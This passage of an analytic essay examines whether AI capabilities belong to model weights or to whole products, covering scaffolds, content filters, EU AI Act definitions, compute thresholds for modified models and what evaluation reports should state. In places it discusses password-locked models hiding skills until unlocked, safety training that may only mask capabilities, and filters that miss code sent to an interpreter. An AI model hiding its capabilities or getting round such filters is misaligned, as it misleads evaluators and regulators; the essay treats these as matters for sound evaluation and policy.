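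*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the better model depended on the scaffold. On 45 programming tasks, each attempted four times, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex CLI scaffold, but lost by 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode. Neither scaffold was better for both models.

They also measured how far each pairing departed from what the averages for its model and scaffold would predict. Their formula is

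Δ = v − (model's average) − (scaffold's average) + (overall average)

where v is the pairing's own result. They applied it to the share of runs that ended normally with a usable result, but it works for other scores too. In the invented table, B averages 30, the tool column averages 40 and the overall average is 20. For B with the tool, Δ is 60 − 30 − 40 + 20, or 10. If the effects simply added up, Δ would be zero for every pairing.

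An evaluator can't tell from even a complete table of scores where a skill's information comes from. Suppose another scaffold adds model A's password to every request. A might score 60 with the password and zero without it, while the smaller model scores zero either way. The high score requires both the model and the scaffold, as it does for B and its tool, but the password, unlike the book, contains nothing about the language. The evaluator would need a further test, such as altering the book, to tell the two cases apart.

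### A perfect content filter

Adding a part can also take an ability away from a system. Suppose a model can write working instructions for a cyberattack, but its developer adds a filter that deletes every reply containing such instructions before it reaches users. The product can't give users the instructions, although the model inside it can write them.

Barack and Jaegle's account allows for this. They hold that anything with a disposition could always be made part of a larger system that lacks that disposition. They would call the filter a fink, although a fink in the usual sense removes the basis of a disposition and the filter doesn't. The filter also doesn't mask the model's disposition to *write* the instructions, because the model writes them before the filter deletes them. The filter stops the instructions from reaching the user, so whether the model can get them to a user depends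 on the filter, just as a city's vulnerability depends on its shield.

On Vetter's account, a glass packed in styrofoam keeps its own potentiality to break, but the glass and styrofoam together have a much weaker potentiality for the glass to break. The model and filter are similar. However, Vetter holds that things can have joint potentialities even when they are far apart, so the pair may still have some potentiality to deliver the instructions, since someone could disconnect the filter. To say that the product lacks the ability, one has to assume that the filter stays connected.

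An evaluator who sent the product a million dangerous requests would never receive the instructions. That result would be correct for the product but would not show what the model can do without the filter. A second evaluator with direct access to the model might get the instructions on the first attempt. The difference between the product and the model matters wherever the law treats models and systems separately. It also matters for theft, because someone who copied only the weights would get the ability without the filter.

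A filter that works perfectly on replies may still miss other outputs. If the model has a code interpreter with internet access, the filter might never check the programs the model sends to the interpreter. The product could then carry out an attack even though it could never give a user instructions for one.

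## Models and AI systems in law and evaluation reports

A content filter can stop a product from doing something that the model inside it can do, so a law or test report has to specify whether it is about the product or the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which this distinction decided who was to blame. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed the developers of the app and not the underlying model because it found that components around the model had brought out the behaviour.

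The model may still have had the capability all along. It might write obscene text only when its input contains certain instructions, and whoever adds those instructions to every conversation bears much of the responsibility. A court can decide who is responsible for an output without deciding whether the capability belongs to the weights.

### What the EU's AI Act regulates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives different duties to companies that supply models and companies that supply AI systems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an amending regulation applies from 27 July 2026, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended definitions. Roughly, an *AI system* is a machine-based system designed to work with some autonomy, and it infers from its input how to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. A *general-purpose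 AI model* is a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products.

The Act doesn't define the term "AI model" on its own, but it comes close in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission says an AI agent will usually count as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

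Definitions of models are scarce elsewhere too. Sun and colleagues searched academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. For neural networks, they propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

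On this proposal, model B alone does not translate on a plain request, but the system made up of model B, an interface and a tool for looking up its grammar book does. The same is true of model A with an interface that adds its password. A law about systems could treat these two products alike, but a law about models would have to specify whether a model "can translate" if it needs text that someone else adds.

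Companies have used the boundary to defend themselves. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators said the system violated privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was separate from its database of facial data. But a system that identifies strangers needs both. Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to privacy law.

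A remedy can also apply to the wrong bearer. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users. The disclosures changed the service, but the weights may still have contained information from that personal data.

### Which legal terms pass the duplication test

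Under the duplication test, a legal term refers to an extrinsic property if it could apply to a thing but not to an exact copy with different surroundings or a different past. The table applies the test to several terms in the Act.

| Term | Bearer | What could differ for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The whole product | Whether anyone designed it |
| Performance | The whole product | The purpose its provider states |
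| General-purpose AI model | The model | Whether anyone has released it |
| High-impact capabilities | The model | What the most advanced models can do |
| Reach | The model | How many people use it |
| Training compute | The model | How it came to exist |

The EU AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose two companies sell identical translation systems, one for reading menus and the other for translating court documents. Under the Act's definition, the first may perform well and the second badly, even though they translate every sentence in the same way.

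The definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", but it excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they release them. The same weights can therefore fall outside the definition before release and inside it afterwards. In legal practice, two copies would rarely differ in this respect, because releasing one copy counts as releasing the model. Meeting the definition is still an extrinsic property, since the company could have kept the same weights to itself.

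The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with *systemic risk*. A model falls into this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Suppose a model scores 75 on an agreed scale in January, when no other model scores higher. By December the best models score 95. The model's weights are the same and it still scores 75, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow for this by stating that the required level will change over time. In McKitrick's terms, this is a non-rigid reading of "the most advanced models". A rigid reading would compare every model with the leading models of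 a particular date, so exact copies would always have the same status.

The word "recorded" may add another outside condition. Read literally, it means that a hidden skill in the most advanced model, like A's ability to translate, would not raise the standard until someone discovered and recorded it.

The capabilities themselves can still be intrinsic. A person stops being the tallest in a room when someone taller enters, even though their own height hasn't changed. Similarly, a model can lose its high-impact status while keeping all its skills. Voudouris and colleagues can therefore hold that capabilities are intrinsic and still accept that *having high-impact capabilities*, as the Act defines it, is extrinsic.

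The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. The amount of training is extrinsic because it is a fact about the model's past, but the Act uses it only as evidence of the model's capabilities. The company that provides the model can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark scores and other information about what the model can do.

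The Commission treats a lower threshold in a similar way. Training with more than 10^23 operations suggests that a model that generates language is a general-purpose one. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

### Reach, tools and safeguards

The Act also connects systemic risk with *reach*. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. One of their examples is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. The effect on public debate is negligible if the model has a hundred users, but could be considerable if it has a hundred million. An exact copy with few users would have the same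 bias without creating the same risk.

Such a model doesn't need to be especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from advanced capabilities, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they say risks from reach are almost certainly materialising already, because so many people use these models.

The Commission considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act when it decides whether to designate a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach. The criteria also include the model's access to tools, which depends on what someone has connected to it, and its ability to learn new tasks. The ability to learn new tasks is closer to what Vetter calls an iterated potentiality, a power to acquire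 further powers, and may be intrinsic to the weights. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, a model below the state of the art may also pose systemic risk because of its scaffolding.

A law about risk can reasonably use extrinsic terms, because the harm a model does depends partly on who uses it and with what tools, just as a city's vulnerability depends partly on its defences. The disadvantage is that a company that hasn't changed its model may acquire new duties because its product became popular, or lose them because a competitor improved.

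Under the Commission's guidelines, outside factors such as more users and better tools can help bring a model into the class with systemic risk. But a provider can't keep a model with high-impact capabilities out of that class by arguing that existing or planned safeguards make it safe. The Commission still treats the model as posing systemic risks, and the provider can count the safeguards only as part of managing them. This is a sensible precaution with a content filter, because the filter can fail, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

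The status of safety training is less clear. A provider *can* argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. If safety training removes a dangerous capability, as Handfield and Bird's view of dispositions suggests, the provider could cite the training in that argument. If the training only masks the capability, as Clarke might say, it is merely a mitigation. The philosophical dispute over whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions could therefore affect how a regulator classifies a model. Evidence that a little further training can restore a hidden capability is a good reason to treat safety training as a mitigation unless the provider can show that the basis of the capability is gone.

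### When a modified model becomes a new one

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but doesn't specify how much change makes a model new. For philosophers who identify a model by its parameters and architecture, any change to the weights makes a new model. A law based on this view would impose a full set of duties on everyone who fine-tuned a model on a few sentences.

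The Commission's guidelines treat changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. A model's *lifecycle* begins with the large training run that gives it its general capabilities. Everything the original provider does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

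A common estimate of the operations needed to train a large language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^25 operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, so another company would have to train the model on more than 5.6 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold.

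Suppose this model is B, and an outsider fine-tunes it with a single pass over ten thousand sentence pairs, each totaling about 60 tokens. This takes 6 × 10^11 × 600,000 = 3.6 × 10^17 operations, about a nine-millionth of the threshold. B can now translate without its grammar book, but the fine-tuning falls far short of making the outsider a provider under this test.

The Commission expects that few modifications now reach the threshold. It set the threshold as a fraction of the computation used to train the original model, rather than a fixed amount, because training on the same data takes more computation when the model is larger. A fixed amount would therefore be stricter for people who modify large models.

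If the outsider doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the original actually took 6 × 10^25 operations and the modification takes 5 × 10^24. Someone who knows the original figure would compare the modification with 2 × 10^25 and not count as a provider. Someone who could neither find nor estimate that figure would compare it with 3.3 × 10^24 and count as one. Two people could therefore produce the same weights, and only one of them would be a provider under this test.

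Who makes the change can matter in the same way. Suppose the original provider and another company independently make the same modification, each using half as much computation as the original training, and end up with identical files. Under the guidelines, the original provider's file is a later stage of the original model, but the other company is the provider of a modified model. So "the same model", in the Commission's sense, is an extrinsic description of a weights file.

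The Commission's approach would be strange as a theory of what a model is, but the Commission is mainly deciding who has to write documentation and assess risks. A provider already has those duties for its own model, while a newcomer may not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

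The amount of computation used to make a small change to a model is a poor guide to the change's effects. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a password-locked model's hidden performance on long-answer tasks with one demonstration. If A's hidden skill were something dangerous rather than translation, an outsider could unlock it with a negligible fraction of the original computation. The Commission's underlying condition might still cover this case, because it includes a significant change in systemic risk as well as in capabilities. Even someone who thinks A's capabilities had not changed, because it had the skill all along, could hardly deny that the risk had changed.

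In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of when an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the question to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its parts have been replaced. Since the law needs an answer anyway, they suggest considering how much the model's behaviour has changed.

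Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to assess how much a change has altered a model. A tester can compare the two versions directly, either by their levels on a range of capabilities or by their answers to individual questions. The tester can also use signs that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data used in the change, after checking that they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

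Comparing behaviour would give better results than counting computation when a small change has a large effect. It would also be unaffected by hardware changes that leave behaviour the same. But it has all the difficulties of testing a model, including hidden skills like A's.

### Computation and secrecy in US rules

US rules also use the amount of training computation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large company could therefore have more duties than a small one for an exact copy of the same frontier model.

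Such a threshold can miss models that learn from other models. In distillation, for example, the EU guidelines do not count the teacher network's training toward the student's total, so a student could acquire skills that took far more computation to develop than its total suggests. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering some models distilled from a frontier model. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature.

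Export rules can apply to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a file that needed a licence would have stopped needing one once its developer published it. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

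A rule about exporting weights applies to the numbers in a file, which are much easier to identify than the bearer of a product's capabilities. But the rule covers only what the file contains. Someone who received B's weights would still need a grammar book, and someone who received A's would need the password or a few fine-tuning examples.

### What evaluators have to try

Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. They can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires evaluators to minimise *under-elicitation*, which occurs when a test fails to bring out what a model can do. Suggested methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computation during the test.

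The effort has to match what realistic misusers could do, and the tools have to match those the model is likely to have in use. This avoids the question of whether a skill belongs to the weights. If misusers could easily find B's grammar book, evaluators should test B with the book, whether the book supplies the skill or only reveals it. The duty also depends on people outside the model. If misusers learned a cheaper method of fine-tuning, an old evaluation might no longer be adequate, even though the weights had not changed.

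A test with safeguards switched off serves a similar purpose. Suppose a model with its filter removed writes a working cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts, and the complete product never delivers one. A report that gave only one of these results under the model's name would mislead some readers.

The same problem arises when a company offers a model through both a public chatbot and an interface for software developers. The chatbot may add hidden instructions, web search and filters that the developer interface leaves out. If a tester uses the developer interface and finds that a tenth of the answers are wrong, the company may object that the chatbot's safeguards were not active. That would be a good objection to the claim that the *chatbot* is wrong a tenth of the time, but it wouldn't show that the test was faulty. The tester could find the chatbot's error rate by asking it the same questions.

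### What a score measures

A score can depend on the tester's choices even when everyone agrees on which model took the test. In the paper Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is not a direct measurement of capability. Treating it as evidence of one requires a theory of what the capability is. They express the point with an equation for the score on a question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

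Here θᵢ is the model's underlying level on the question, s(xᵢ) the effect of how the tester words it, r(h) the effect of settings such as temperature, g(c) the effect of context such as hidden instructions, and εᵢ random error. The dots stand for other influences. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but the effects of settings and context don't cancel out if they stay the same throughout the test.

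Many recent models have an *effort* setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Suppose a model scores 60 at normal effort with no hidden instructions. High effort raises the score by 12 points, and a certain set of hidden instructions lowers it by 7. One tester uses high effort without the instructions and reports 72. Another uses normal effort with the instructions and reports 53. The weights are the same in both tests, so the 19-point difference comes from the effort setting and the instructions.

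It is hard to say what the underlying level of 60 is, however, because a model can't answer a question without some settings. Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, but there is no equally natural way to average over effort settings. Reporting a score for each setting, as Voudouris and colleagues' account suggests, may be better than looking for one number that belongs to the weights alone. A leaderboard that lists the effort setting beside the model's name makes clear that the score belongs to the model and setting together.

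Jo and Wilson also show that different theories of capability give different results from the same answers. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm. But the word-category questions were harder, so the model had higher ability on that task under a theory that accounts for difficulty.

Another comparison produced two estimates of social reasoning skill for the same, unchanged models. Under one theory, poor answers to questions about film recommendations were due to weak social reasoning. The other theory also allowed for a lack of general knowledge, and gave a much higher estimate of the models' social reasoning.

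A low score may also have a cause other than a lack of capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is able to assign staff to tasks well but may do it badly because it is biased about age or gender. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted models' performance better than either did alone.

A score based on speed can easily be credited to the wrong thing. In tests of people, response time can reveal how fluent they are. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's response time depends largely on hardware, network delays and how many requests the server processes together. The amount of text the model generates while reasoning may be more informative, though prompts and the company's policies affect that too.

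Some scores compare models with people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. A horizon of two hours is therefore relationally specified. If it refers to the times that particular people took on a fixed set of tasks, it can be a fact about the model and its scaffold. But if "skilled people" means whoever is skilled at the time, better training for programmers could shorten the model's horizon without changing the model.

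### What a report needs to state

Jo and Wilson propose an *Evaluation Card*, on which evaluators would explain four decisions.

1. **Meaning of capability.** They say what a higher score means, such as a higher average or the mastery of particular skills.
2. **Structure of the task.** They say whether the questions draw on different skills and, if so, how those skills are related.
3. **Sources of systematic variation.** They say which influences, such as wording, settings and earlier conversation, they held fixed and which they averaged over.
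4. **Robustness checks.** Where possible, they analyse the results under other plausible theories and try to explain any differences.

Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are just quick tools for engineers, who don't need a theory of capability to see whether a new version is better. They reply that this use is legitimate, but that engineers who use benchmarks this way still assume that some kinds of variation matter and others don't. Stating these assumptions becomes more important when other people use the scores for purposes the engineers didn't intend.

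The card would make many reports clearer, but a report could answer all four questions and still leave it unclear whether a score belongs to the weights or to a product. To give its claim a definite bearer, a report also needs to state:

- **The object.** This could be a particular weights file, including its number format, or a particular product on a particular date. A rounded copy of the weights is a different object from the original.
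- **The means of access.** The tester may have used the weights directly, a developer interface or a public chatbot, with or without its filters.
- **The added text.** This includes hidden instructions, examples and reference material, since a prompt may supply part of the skill.
- **The settings.** These include the sampling method, the effort level, the number of attempts and the way the tester chose among the answers.
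- **The software.** The scaffold, the tools and any internet access may account for part of the result.
- **Any further training.** The report should describe the data and the method as well as the amount, because a small amount can reveal a skill or teach a simple one.
- **The standard of success.** "Can translate" might mean translating acceptably once in 256 attempts or nearly every time.
- **The comparison, if there is one.** A claim that a model is among the most advanced needs a date and the names of the other models.

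For B, a report might say that a particular weights file, run in BF16 at temperature zero with a particular grammar book in the prompt, translated 300 of 500 new sentences acceptably on the first attempt. People who disagree about whether the book supplied the skill or only revealed it can all accept that statement.

An outside tester often can't provide all these details because companies may keep their instructions and filters secret. The tester can still name the product, the date and the exact questions, and attribute the score to the product as it was publicly available that day. The tester shouldn't guess how much of the result was due to the weights, though the company may know.
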